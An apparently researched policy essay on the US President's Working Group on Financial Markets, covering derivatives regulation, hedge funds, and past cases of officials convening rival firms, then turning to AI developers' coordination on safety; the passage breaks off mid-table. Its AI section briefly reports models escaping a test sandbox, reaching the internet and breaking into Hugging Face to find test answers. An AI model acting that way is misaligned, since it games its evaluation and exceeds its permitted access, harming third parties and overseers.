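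The law generally required futures to trade on exchanges supervised by the CFTC, and nobody had settled whether swaps were legally futures. In 1993 the CFTC avoided the question by exempting most swaps between large or sophisticated parties, as long as they negotiated each contract individually and did not trade on a common platform. The agency kept its powers against fraud and manipulation.

By 1998 the derivatives market had changed. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, put outstanding interest-rate and currency derivatives at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, up 62 per cent in 18 months. This was the notional amount, on which the parties calculate their payments. She estimated the contracts' market value at about 3 per cent of that, or $860 billion. Some swaps had become standardised, and the London Clearing House had asked permission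 to clear them. There had also been large losses on derivatives. Orange County, California, had gone bankrupt after such losses, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay it $400 million.

Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, raised the subject of regulating derivatives at a meeting of the Working Group in April 1998. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* relies mainly on handwritten notes of the meeting, which the Clinton Presidential Library later released. It is unclear who took the notes or whether they record anyone's exact words. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin described the financial community as "petrified" and warned that if Born asked the public for comments, the Treasury would announce that her agency had no jurisdiction. Greenspan feared that trading would move to London. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's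 chairman, thought it "problematic" for the CFTC to discuss changes publicly without the other agencies' support. Born thought Rubin was asking her agency not to uphold the law.

She went ahead on 7 May with a concept release, a document in which an agency asks questions before deciding whether to propose rules. The CFTC (1998) asked about clearing, capital, record-keeping and sales practices, and whether industry bodies might deal with some of the problems. It left every existing exemption in force, invited evidence for loosening or tightening the rules, and promised to apply any new obligations only to future contracts.

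Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt issued a joint statement the same day expressing "grave concerns". On 5 June they sent Congress a bill that would temporarily bar the CFTC from making rules on swaps, give some legal protection to existing contracts, and have the Working Group study the market and report within a year.

Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, defended the bill before the Senate agriculture committee in July. He argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures. But the law banned futures on individual companies' securities, and the CFTC could not make exceptions. If swaps on such securities were futures, they were illegal, and a party that had lost money might refuse to pay. On this view, merely asking how the CFTC should regulate swaps put existing contracts in doubt. Market participants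 had told the Treasury that business was starting to move abroad.

Summers also argued that the case for regulation was weak because most parties to swaps were financial institutions that could protect themselves, and because interest rates and currencies were harder to manipulate than crop prices. He concluded that those who wanted new rules should have to prove the need for them.

Born objected that the bill would stop her agency from acting even in an emergency and would hand the review of its policies to "an ad hoc coordinating body with no budget, no staff and little expertise". She quoted Greenspan, who had said in May that nobody would know how vulnerable the derivatives market was until something tested it.

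Some people in the White House also had doubts. Sarah Rosen, an economic adviser, wrote in an email quoted by Project On Government Oversight that the Treasury's reasoning would rule out discussing regulation of any market. Summers had an answer, since the CFTC had reviewed other rules without alarming anyone and the legal uncertainty applied only to swaps. But the second part of the bill, which protected existing contracts, dealt with much of that uncertainty without requiring a ban on new rules.

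Born promised not to propose any rules until Congress reconvened in 1999. Congress imposed a moratorium anyway in October 1998, a month after the Federal Reserve arranged for banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with large derivatives positions. The moratorium lasted until 30 March 1999, and Born left office in June.

### The November 1999 report and the law that followed

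The Working Group completed its study under a new CFTC chairman, William Rainer. In the President’s Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the four members found "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating privately negotiated swaps as futures. They unanimously recommended that Congress:

- exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law;
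- exclude electronic systems on which such parties traded for themselves;
- permit clearing houses for swaps, as long as a regulator supervised each one;
- let the CFTC act against firms that defrauded small investors in foreign currency.

The members did not want the exclusion to cover commodities in limited supply, such as crops and metals, because traders had tried to corner those markets. They also accepted that electronic trading might later need some regulation, and promised to keep watching it.

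The agencies reached unanimity only after some drafting. In *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, a memo written at the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, Williams (1999) noted that they had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences. In the published text, the other three members still wanted to narrow the CFTC's exclusive authority over futures, and the CFTC asked for more time to consider the change.

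In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which followed the report's general approach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The act also exempted much private trading in energy and metals, going further than the group had advised. Critics later called this exemption the Enron loophole, after the energy-trading company that collapsed in 2001. The group had never had so much influence on legislation, and the largest dealers also wanted what it recommended.

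### Did the group help to cause the 2008 crisis?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, called the 2000 Act a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis" in 2011 (quoted by Project On Government Oversight). The notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide had grown from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. It had $79 billion of derivatives exposure to mortgage-related investments, and the government had to bail it out.

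The commission also blamed AIG's poor risk management, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. AIG had placed its financial products business in London and chosen a weak American regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Credit default swaps closely resemble insurance, so state insurance regulators might have intervened, but deregulation barred them. The commission was not a neutral judge of the dispute, since Born was a member and the four Republican appointees refused to endorse its report.

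Defenders of the 1999 approach deny that a lack of regulation was the problem. *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* (Michel, 2015), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls that idea "demonstrably false". The Working Group had pointed out in 1999 that most swap dealers were either banks or affiliates of firms that already had a federal supervisor. AIG also had a federal supervisor, but it still sold protection it could not pay for.

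A better defence is that the market was different when the members wrote. Interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98 per cent of over-the-counter derivatives at the end of 1998, so credit default swaps were a very small share. The members also asked for regulated clearing houses, and Congress provided for them, but no dealer had to use one and AIG's swaps remained private contracts.

The members' promise to keep watching the market had little effect. After Congress wrote the exclusion into law, regulators could not reverse it themselves, however much the market changed. The group called for central clearing of credit default swaps in November 2008, two months after AIG's rescue. Congress required clearing for many swaps in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

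Several of those responsible later changed their position. Summers told the commission that by 2008 the rules on derivatives were "manifestly inadequate". Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong and he had been wrong to listen to them. Rubin told the commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition had been "insurmountable". If so, Rubin, the group's chairman, treated the wishes of the firms he was supposed to consult as a limit on what the government could do.

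It is hard to say how much the 2000 Act contributed to a crisis that began with bad mortgages, but the case against the group's conduct in 1998 does not depend on the answer. Born had proposed to gather information about a fast-growing market, and the other members used their combined influence with Congress to stop her agency from acting on what it learned.

### Hedge funds and market discipline

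The group placed the same trust in sophisticated firms when it turned to hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and the wealthy. LTCM, one such fund, had lost more than 90 per cent of its capital in 1998. Federal regulators had been relying on LTCM's lenders and trading partners to restrain it, but these banks and securities firms had failed to enforce their own risk standards, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

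The group published its report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, in April 1999 and named excessive leverage, or investing with too much borrowed money, as the main problem. But it did not propose to regulate hedge funds directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* explained that the group considered market discipline the best defence, meaning that lenders and trading partners would protect themselves by refusing to deal with a fund that took too much risk. The group recommended that large hedge funds publish more information and that banks manage their exposures better. LTCM's lenders had just failed to protect themselves, so the group was relying on improvements to the same mechanism that had broken down.

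The members also wanted the SEC and the CFTC to have more power to collect information from the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms, but Greenspan declined to endorse this. Congress gave the SEC authority over investment bank groups that volunteered for supervision, but not the broader powers the GAO had suggested. It passed no law requiring hedge funds to publish more information. A proposal to let firms offset their contracts with a bankrupt trading partner had wide support, but it was attached to a disputed bankruptcy bill and did not become law until 2005.

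Another weakness is that a committee of regulators has difficulty investigating failures of regulation, as the drafting of the hedge fund report shows. In a memo found by Project On Government Oversight, Douglas Elmendorf, an economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, suggested blaming financial innovation for making the existing rules inadequate. He was not sure how much this explained, but called it a convenient argument because it "absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

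The GAO had recommended that the four agencies find better ways to assess risks that crossed from one industry into another. When the GAO followed up a few years later, the CFTC pointed to the group's regular discussions and its role in coordinating the reopening of the markets after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The GAO called these steps significant but concluded that "agencies still react to problems as they arise."

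In February 2007 the group issued principles for hedge funds and other private pools of capital. The members again relied on market discipline and saw no need for new legislation. The group then set up two private-sector committees, which wrote voluntary guidance for fund managers and investors. By August 2007 the mortgage crisis had spread to credit markets around the world.

The group's next major document was a policy statement on the crisis, dated 13 March 2008. The members blamed lax mortgage lending, investors who had relied too heavily on credit ratings, flawed ratings and poor risk management at large banks. They acknowledged that regulation had not corrected these weaknesses. Their recommendations included national licensing standards for mortgage brokers, which Congress enacted in July. They also asked dealers to process derivatives trades more reliably. On the evening of 13 March,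 the investment bank Bear Stearns told officials it was running out of cash, and within three days JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy it with help from the Federal Reserve. The group's diagnosis was largely sound, but it came too late to prevent the damage.

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a larger committee of regulators with powers set out in statute. The Working Group continued alongside it.

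### A telephone call and two reports

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin convened the group by telephone on 24 December 2018, after a steep fall in share prices. The day before, he had phoned the heads of the six largest American banks and announced that they had ample money to lend. Few investors had been worried about the banks' cash, and the announcement made some wonder what the Treasury knew. The S&P 500 fell by 2.7 per cent on the day of the group's call, then rose by almost 5 per cent when trading resumed after Christmas. Neither move can safely be attributed to the call, which led to no recommendations. But the call showed that convening the group to calm investors can itself unsettle them.

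In December 2020, the group published a report on money market funds. These funds invest in short-term debt and let customers withdraw their money daily, so many companies treat them like bank accounts. Since 2014 the SEC had allowed some funds to charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if their most easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. In March 2020 customers withdrew about 30 per cent of the money in one important class of funds within two weeks, and the Federal Reserve had to provide emergency lending.

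The members thought the 30 per cent threshold might have sped up the withdrawals, because customers wanted to leave before a fund could lock them in. Critics of circuit breakers fear the same effect. The report set out ten possible reforms without choosing between them. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the threshold and suspensions, and required funds to hold more assets they could sell quickly.

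In November 2021, the group and two bank regulators published a report on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They mainly asked Congress to allow only insured banks to issue them. Congress took almost four years to pass a law, and the law also let approved nonbank companies issue stablecoins.

### The "Plunge Protection Team"

Many people know the Working Group only as the "Plunge Protection Team", a name that comes from a Washington Post headline of 23 February 1997. The article described the group's planning for a market emergency. People soon used the phrase to claim that the group secretly props up share prices in a falling market, by buying shares or index futures itself or by persuading large banks to do so.

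People who believe this often cite Robert Heller, a former member of the Federal Reserve's board, who proposed in the Wall Street Journal that the central bank support the market by buying index futures. His article shows that he thought the idea workable, but not that anyone carried it out. Sprott Asset Management, an investment firm, argued in a 2005 report that there was little doubt the group had intervened. The writer Kevin Phillips reached a similar conclusion in his book *Bad Money* (2008), though he acknowledged having no first-hand knowledge.

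Charles Biderman, who ran the research firm TrimTabs, could not trace enough money from the usual investors to explain the rise in share prices after the 2008 crisis, so he suspected that the government was supplying the rest. But nobody can identify every buyer. His argument also assumes that prices rise only when new money comes in. Every share that one investor buys is sold by another, and prices can rise because sellers start asking for more.

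The group has no money or trading desk, so any purchases would have to go through the Treasury, the Federal Reserve or private banks. Those purchases would leave records with brokers and clearing houses, but nobody has produced any. If the group has been trying to prevent plunges, it has done it poorly. American shares lost more than half their value between October 2007 and March 2009, and trading halted four times in March 2020. Believers can reply that prices would otherwise have fallen further, but that makes the claim impossible to disprove.

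The group's secrecy helped the story survive. The group publishes reports but not minutes. Officials have good reasons to discuss a possible bank failure or market closure in private, but when the group announces that it has met without saying what members discussed, people have to guess. Detailed notes have come out for only one meeting, in April 1998, which was about whether to regulate derivatives. The public had a strong interest in that argument but learned what was said only years after the decision.

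### The digital-asset group of 2025

On 23 January 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order creating a similar group for cryptocurrencies, the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets. It was part of the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, chaired it. Its members included the Treasury and commerce secretaries, the attorney general, several senior White House officials, and the chairmen of the SEC and the CFTC. The Federal Reserve had no seat, although it supervises many of the banks that deal with cryptocurrency firms.

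This gave the White House much more control than it had over the 1988 group, in which three of the four members led independent agencies. The new group also had a narrower task. According to Latham & Watkins' *US Crypto Policy Tracker*, the order gave it 180 days to propose a federal framework for digital assets. The president had already declared his support for the industry.

The group published its 166-page report on 30 July 2025, about a week late. According to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the White House Crypto Report*, it called for larger American digital-asset markets and an end to "regulation by enforcement", the industry's term for a regulator's habit of suing firms instead of first writing clear rules. The members wanted Congress to decide which assets the SEC would regulate and which the CFTC would. They also opposed a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve,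 as Faegre Drinker's *Report Released by Presidential Working Group Expresses Optimism Regarding Digital Asset Markets* noted.

The Digital Chamber (2025), a trade association for the industry, said the group had adopted several of its most important recommendations. These included that the CFTC should regulate direct trading in digital assets that are not securities, and that the SEC should consider exempting some sales of new tokens from registration. Companies got much of what they wanted even though none sat on the group.

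Much of the legislation was already under way when the report came out. Trump had signed the stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, on 18 July, and the House had passed the CLARITY Act, a bill on the wider market, on 17 July (Latham & Watkins, *Presidential Working Group Issues Report and Recommendations on Digital Asset Markets*, 2025). The report could therefore only urge agencies to carry out the first and the Senate to take up the second. Its recommendations to regulators drew a quicker response. On 31 July, the day after publication, SEC chairman Paul Atkins, a member of the group, announced a programme to rewrite his agency's rules for digital assets.

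## When have officials got rival financial firms to act together?

American officials have called rival banks and securities firms together several times since 1987, but seldom through the Working Group. Most invitations came from the Treasury or the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the central bank that deals with Wall Street every day. Of the five cases below, the Working Group convened only the hedge fund committees of 2007.

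| Case | Who called the firms | What each firm stood to lose | Power of the convener | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | New York Fed | Its loans, if a borrower failed; far more if payments stopped everywhere | Supervised the banks' parent companies and could supply cash | Banks kept lending |
| September 1998 | New York Fed | Up to about $300 million | None over the failing fund; supervised some of its creditors | 14 firms invested $3.6 billion and two refused |
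| 2005–06 | New York Fed, with other regulators | Little from errors; customers, if it tightened its terms alone | Every firm had a supervisor in the room | Overdue paperwork fell by 94 per cent |
| 2007–09 | Working Group | Little at once; perhaps stricter regulation later | Little direct power over hedge funds | Voluntary guidance |
| September 2008 | Treasury and New York Fed | Possibly its own survival | Broad, but the Treasury ruled out public money | No rescue |

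### Telephone calls to the banks, October 1987

On the morning after the 1987 crash, members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house had to pay margin calls about ten times the usual size before the market opened. They borrowed from four Chicago banks that handled the exchange's payments. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) reports that the sums exceeded these banks' lending limits. Many of the borrowers belonged to Wall Street firms, which would normally repay the Chicago banks with money borrowed in New York, so the payments depended on banks in both cities.

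A bank that refused to lend to securities firms would have protected itself if one failed. But if several banks had refused, firms would have missed their payments, and the losses could have reached every bank.

E. Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, and his aides telephoned the heads of the big New York banks. One banker summed up their message for the Wall Street Journal as "We're here. Whatever you need, we'll give you." After Corrigan called John Reed, the chairman of Citicorp, the bank's lending to securities firms reached $1.4 billion on 20 October, up from a normal $200 million to $400 million. The Fed also placed examiners in major banks to watch for runs, and supplied the markets with enough cash to push down short-term interest rates. Corrigan needed only a separate decision from each bank, so the banks did not have to negotiate with each other.

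The clearing house's members made their payments before trading opened. Bernhardt and Eckblad report in *Stock Market Crash of 1987* that the ten largest New York banks nearly doubled their lending to securities firms that week. They also quote the economist Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve and argued in 1990 that the loans "must have been a money-losing strategy" for the banks, since otherwise the Fed would not have needed to persuade them to lend.

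Bernanke's argument holds only if the calls changed the banks' minds, which is hard to establish. The SEC found that banks had paid more attention to collateral but had generally followed their existing lending procedures, so they might have made some of the loans anyway. The calls probably helped, but the Fed had also publicly promised liquidity that morning, which made it safer for the banks to agree.

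### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998

In 1998 the New York Fed needed a group of firms to make a joint decision and split the cost. The hedge fund LTCM, the subject of the Working Group's 1999 report, had more than 75 trading partners. If it defaulted, they would all try to sell its collateral and replace their contracts with it at the same time, and prices would move against them. William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, told Congress that this might have cost them several billion dollars. He said he had acted because he feared that credit markets, already shaken by Russia's default in August, might stop working for a day or more (McDonough 1998).

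On Sunday 20 September his colleague Peter Fisher visited LTCM with a Treasury official and found that its positions were much larger than market participants had thought. On Tuesday morning Fisher invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to breakfast, and the Swiss bank UBS joined them later. The firms considered three options and concluded that they could not take either the bonds or the shares out of the fund, which left a joint investment by its creditors. That evening they proposed this to a wider group of 13 firms, who disagreed over how much each should pay.

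When the talks resumed on Wednesday, McDonough suspended them almost at once because a group led by the investor Warren Buffett had offered to buy the fund. The offer lapsed at 12:30 pm. The creditors had no other plan and little time, because a $500 million loan to LTCM was due that day, according to Brookings' *Bailing Out the Billion Bettors*. By about 6 pm, 14 firms had agreed to invest $3.625 billion for 90 per cent of the fund. They put its managers under an oversight committee. The fund had returned all the money by the end of 1999, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*.

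The New York Fed gave the firms a place to meet, shared what its staff had learned about the fund's positions, and warned of the danger of a disorderly collapse. It did not lend money or guarantee anything. McDonough testified that his officials stayed out of the working groups and the bargaining over terms, and that none of them "pressured anyone". According to GAO's *Questions Concerning LTCM and Our Responses*, industry officials who knew about the talks told the agency that the New York Fed had acted as an "honest broker".

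The hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller gave a competing account in which the Fed played a larger part. He claimed that the firms had first planned to liquidate LTCM quickly and that the Fed changed their minds (CNNfn, *LTCM bailout was Plan B*, 1998). He said he had inside knowledge of the meeting, but his claim is second-hand.

The firms had a good financial reason to join. Region Focus (2009), the Richmond Fed's magazine, reported that officials had seen estimates that a collapse would cost about 17 banks $3 billion to $5 billion in total, or up to $300 million each. The 14 firms invested an average of about $260 million each, and they had a fair chance of getting it back. InvestmentNews' *Bailout bunch draws ire of own investors* (1998) reported that some shareholders were nevertheless angry that the firms had given a reckless client more money.

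McDonough did not name the two firms that declined, but most accounts identify Bear Stearns as one of them. Bear Stearns cleared LTCM's trades, and its executives reportedly said this exposed the firm to enough risk already. A clearing broker also holds collateral from its customer, so a collapse may have looked less costly to Bear Stearns than to the others. The Fed could not order Bear Stearns to pay, because the SEC regulated securities firms and the Fed had no legal power to make any creditor invest in a hedge fund. The remaining firms could afford to go ahead without Bear Stearns, so it benefited from an orderly rescue without contributing.

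Critics doubt that the rescue was necessary. Greenspan told Congress that he put the chance of a general collapse "significantly below 50 percent", but still high enough to worry him. *The costs and benefits of moral suasion* (Furfine, 2001) examined the rescuing firms' unsecured borrowing in the days before the rescue. It found that they borrowed somewhat less at the height of the crisis, but by choice, with no sign that lenders were turning them away. Other critics feared that the rescue would encourage large firms to take risks because they expected officials to save them. Even if the critics are right, rivals who could not agree on Tuesday night had a deal by Wednesday evening.

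### Fourteen dealers and their unconfirmed trades, 2005–06

The New York Fed's next large effort concerned a backlog of unconfirmed derivatives trades. When two parties agree on a trade, each should confirm the terms in writing so that they catch mistakes before anyone pays. In the market for credit default swaps and similar contracts, dealers still did much of this by fax. The average number of trades a week at large firms rose from 644 in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005, and the backlog grew. By the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, of which 97,650 were more than 30 days old. These figures come from GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a review that members of Congress had requested.

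Hedge funds made the problem worse. A fund that wanted to leave a contract early often transferred its side to another dealer without telling the original dealer, which might learn of the change only when a quarterly payment arrived from a different firm. The standard contract required the original dealer's consent, but dealers accepted transfers after the fact because a dealer that enforced the rule alone would have lost customers to the others. Such transfers made up 13 per cent of trading but 40 per cent of the oldest unconfirmed trades.

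Supervisors had known about the backlogs since late 2003 and had dealt with them one dealer at a time. In February 2005 the British regulator wrote to dealers about them. Wood's *Crackdown on credit derivatives processing* describes how regulators had prodded dealers for some time, with some improvement but not enough. No single regulator supervised all 14 firms or knew the size of the whole backlog.

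In September 2005 the New York Fed called the dealers and their American, British, German and Swiss supervisors to a meeting. A few weeks later the dealers wrote to the Fed promising to cut the backlog by set dates, use electronic confirmation and stop accepting transfers without consent. They also agreed to report monthly. Each dealer gave its figures to its own supervisor and to Markit, a data company, which combined them so that dealers could compare themselves with the average without seeing a competitor's numbers.

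| End of month | Dealers reporting | Promised cut since September 2005 | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 14 | | 97,650 | |
| January 2006 | 14 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| April 2006 | 14 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| June 2006 | 14 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 2006 | 14 | | 5,558 | 94% |
| November 2006 | 16 | | 5,802 | |
| December 2006 | 17 | | 8,282 | |
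| January 2007 | 18 | | 6,784 | |
| February 2007 | 18 | | 7,380 | |
| March 2007 | 18 | | 11,940 | |

Staff from two dealers would clear old trades by sitting in a room and comparing their records until nearly all matched. Between September 2005 and October 2006, the share of trades that the dealers confirmed electronically rose from 46 to 85 per cent. The new rule on transfers largely needed no outside enforcement, because most transfers went to another dealer and a competitor would soon find out if a dealer took one without consent. Some hedge funds hesitated to sign because they feared that dealers would be slow to consent, so the dealers promised to answer within two hours. By the end of November 2005, 2,000 firms had signed.

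The GAO judged the initiative a success. The dealers and other firms it interviewed all thought the regulators had been instrumental, in part because their involvement helped persuade reluctant customers to accept the new rule. But some of the solution was already in place. The industry's trade association had published the rule on transfers shortly before the September meeting, after three years of attempts to fix the problem. Electronic confirmation had been spreading since 2003. The regulators probably made the change faster and more complete.

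The improvement partly lasted. The backlog more than doubled between October 2006 and March 2007, although four more dealers had begun reporting and monthly trading had risen by about four-fifths. In March 2008, 18 banks made new promises, and the Fed said the backlog had fallen by 85 per cent since 2005, according to Finextra's *Fed warns of persistent processing problems in OTC derivatives market* (2008). In January 2007, the dealers met a similar target for derivatives based on shares, but that backlog was growing again by the end of March because staff still processed most of those trades by hand.

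The initiative also did nothing to limit how much protection a firm such as AIG could sell, which was the main danger in the market. Accurate records only showed a dealer what it had bought and from whom. Rivals agreed on a task that required little sacrifice and saved them trouble, but each firm still decided how much risk to take.

### The hedge fund committees, 2007–09

The Working Group itself tried to bring firms together in September 2007, when it announced two private committees to turn its hedge fund principles into best practices. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2009), the asset managers' committee had representatives of ten leading American hedge funds, while the investors' committee included pension funds, endowments, foundations and labour organisations. Eric Mindich, who ran the hedge fund Eton Park, chaired the managers' committee.

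The Working Group's two hedge fund committees came closest to the "private sector solutions" in the 1988 executive order. Officials asked competing managers to write standards for their own industry, and the managers' customers sat on a parallel committee. The managers' standards covered disclosure, valuation, risk management, trading operations, and compliance and conflicts of interest. Both committees published drafts on 15 April 2008 and took comments for 60 days. The final versions came out on 16 January 2009 (Hedge Fund Law Report, 2009), almost 16 months after the Working Group announced the committees and four months after the worst of the financial crisis began.

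The practices were not binding, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *US President's Working Group*. A fund could ignore them without penalty, and the Working Group had little means of pressuring it. In 2006 a federal appeals court had struck down an SEC rule that would have required most hedge fund advisers to register with the agency. Large investors could have refused to deal with funds that fell short, but the committees set no deadline for compliance and no way to measure it.

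It is unclear how many funds changed their practices. Some of the managers on the committee probably followed much of the guidance already, since they wrote it. The funds did not report regularly as the derivatives dealers did, so outsiders could not tell whether a fund that praised the practices had adopted them. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required advisers to most large hedge funds to register with the SEC.

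### The Lehman weekend, September 2008

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, officials tried the 1998 method again. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, brought the heads of the largest Wall Street firms to the New York Fed to save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that was running out of lenders. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, also attended, according to 6abc's *Emergency meeting held to discuss Lehman Brothers* (2008). They had until Sunday evening in New York, when Asian markets opened for Monday.

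Paulson told the bankers that the government would not put up money. They had some reason to doubt him, because the Federal Reserve had helped Bear Stearns six months earlier. A firm that expected the government to give way would gain by holding back its own contribution.

Even so, by Sunday the rivals had provisionally agreed to help finance property assets that Barclays, a British bank, did not want to take on if it bought Lehman. But Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Neither the American officials nor the assembled firms controlled that decision, and the rescue failed because of it. Bank of America, the other possible buyer, had turned to Merrill Lynch instead. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

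The bankers were also in a much weaker position than in 1998. Bernanke later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that all but one of the most important American financial firms had been at serious risk of failure that autumn. John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch and sold it that weekend, recalled that the chief executives mainly discussed "How do we prevent the next firm from going under?" He told Ivry, Harper and Pittman (2009) that they should have talked much more about what Lehman's bankruptcy would do to the markets. Lehman had over $600 billion of assets of doubtful value, so the firms could not know how large a bill they were agreeing to share.

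People still argue about whether the government could have paid to rescue Lehman. Bernanke said in 2010 that officials could have saved the firm only by breaking the law. The economist Laurence Ball replied in a book that Lehman had "ample collateral" for a loan that would have prevented its sudden bankruptcy. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) presents both claims. If Ball is right, officials chose to give up their strongest means of persuasion. In 1987 the Fed had offered banks cash while asking them to take risks. In 2008 it announced new lending to investment banks that Sunday, but only to protect the surviving firms.

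At a Federal Reserve meeting just after the bankruptcy, Bernanke said the government should have a structure in place before a crisis that sets out when and on what terms it will intervene, according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*. Fleming and Liu drew a similar conclusion from the LTCM rescue, which succeeded but left markets in turmoil while everyone waited for the outcome.

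### Which conditions went with success

Firms cooperated most readily when failing to agree would hurt them all and they could afford the remedy. Both conditions held for the banks in 1987, LTCM's creditors and the derivatives dealers. For the dealers, the remedy cost little and the main risk was losing customers by acting first. By contrast, a hedge fund that ignored the best practices faced no immediate loss. The shared danger was greatest during the Lehman weekend, but many of the firms were struggling to save themselves.

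Measurable targets mattered when firms had to keep a promise for months. A loan or a payment into a rescue fund takes a day, and everyone can see whether it has happened. The dealers had to change their daily routines, and their monthly figures showed whether they were doing so. The hedge fund committees also wanted lasting changes in conduct but had no comparable figures.

Deadlines also helped. In 1998 and 2008 they came from the markets, while the dealers accepted theirs in a letter to the New York Fed. But a tight deadline can also leave too little time to get around a legal obstacle, as happened over the Lehman weekend.

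The importance of supervision is harder to judge. Bernanke (2007), in *Central Banking and Bank Supervision in the United States*, credited the Fed's success in such episodes partly to the information and relationships it gained by supervising banks, though he was arguing for the Fed to keep that role. The dealers' record supports his view, since each had a supervisor who could check its figures and return to the subject at the next examination. But several of the firms that rescued LTCM, including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, were securities firms that the Fed did not supervise. Their own exposure seems to have been enough to make them take part. And in 2008 there was no deal even though several supervisors were present.

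Five cases cannot show which of these conditions is necessary. They are all well known, and firms may have quietly declined many other calls from officials. Only one of the five ended in open failure, and it differed from the others in several ways, including the size of the bill and the health of the firms. Much of the testimony comes from officials defending their own decisions. The dealers' case is the best evidence, because the same firms had the same problem before and after the New York Fed called them in, but the industry had already begun to change by then.

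In the five efforts and the trading halts of 1988, firms never had to give up their main business for more than a few hours. In 1987, banks lent more than usual, and the dealers traded more while they cleared their backlog. AI developers would sacrifice more, and for longer, if they paused development of the most capable models.

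## What do AI developers want government to convene them for?

AI developers could cooperate on safety in four main ways: warning each other about incidents and vulnerabilities, testing their models in the same way, agreeing on what a model must pass before release, and slowing down together, which they call pacing. They already share some warnings and testing methods among themselves. In 2026 several of them asked the US government to help with pacing, because a firm that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it.

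### What developers already share

Warning other firms about incidents is the easiest way for AI developers to cooperate. Doing so promptly is embarrassing, but it does not delay a product. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking skills and went looking for the answers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

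Common tests take more work. If all developers use the same tests, outsiders can compare their models, and no firm can choose an easier version for itself. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls for developers to write standard tests together and "red-team" each other's models, which means trying to make them misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic tried red-teaming each other's models in 2025, using models that were already public. Testing before release is more delicate because the tester learns what a rival is about to sell.

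The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works mainly on sharing warnings and testing models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum also publishes guidance on how to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each developer still decides which tests to run and what to do about the results.

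A common release standard would remove part of that choice by setting the results at which a firm had to hold a model back. Developers now write their own standards. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk defined in its policy, until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A firm that judges itself against its own rule while its competitors keep selling has a reason to read the rule leniently. In mid-2026 federal officials also began delaying particular models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but published few rules for doing so.

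Under a release standard, a firm that holds back a finished model loses sales but can keep using the model internally to build the next one. Pacing would restrain that internal work too. Neither the Forum nor any other industry body has taken on coordinating pacing.

### Why nobody slows down alone

A made-up example with two evenly matched developers shows the difficulty. Each earns 10 if both slow down. If only one slows down, the other takes 5 of its business. But each developer that stays at full speed also makes a serious accident more likely, and that added risk costs them 4 each.

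| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
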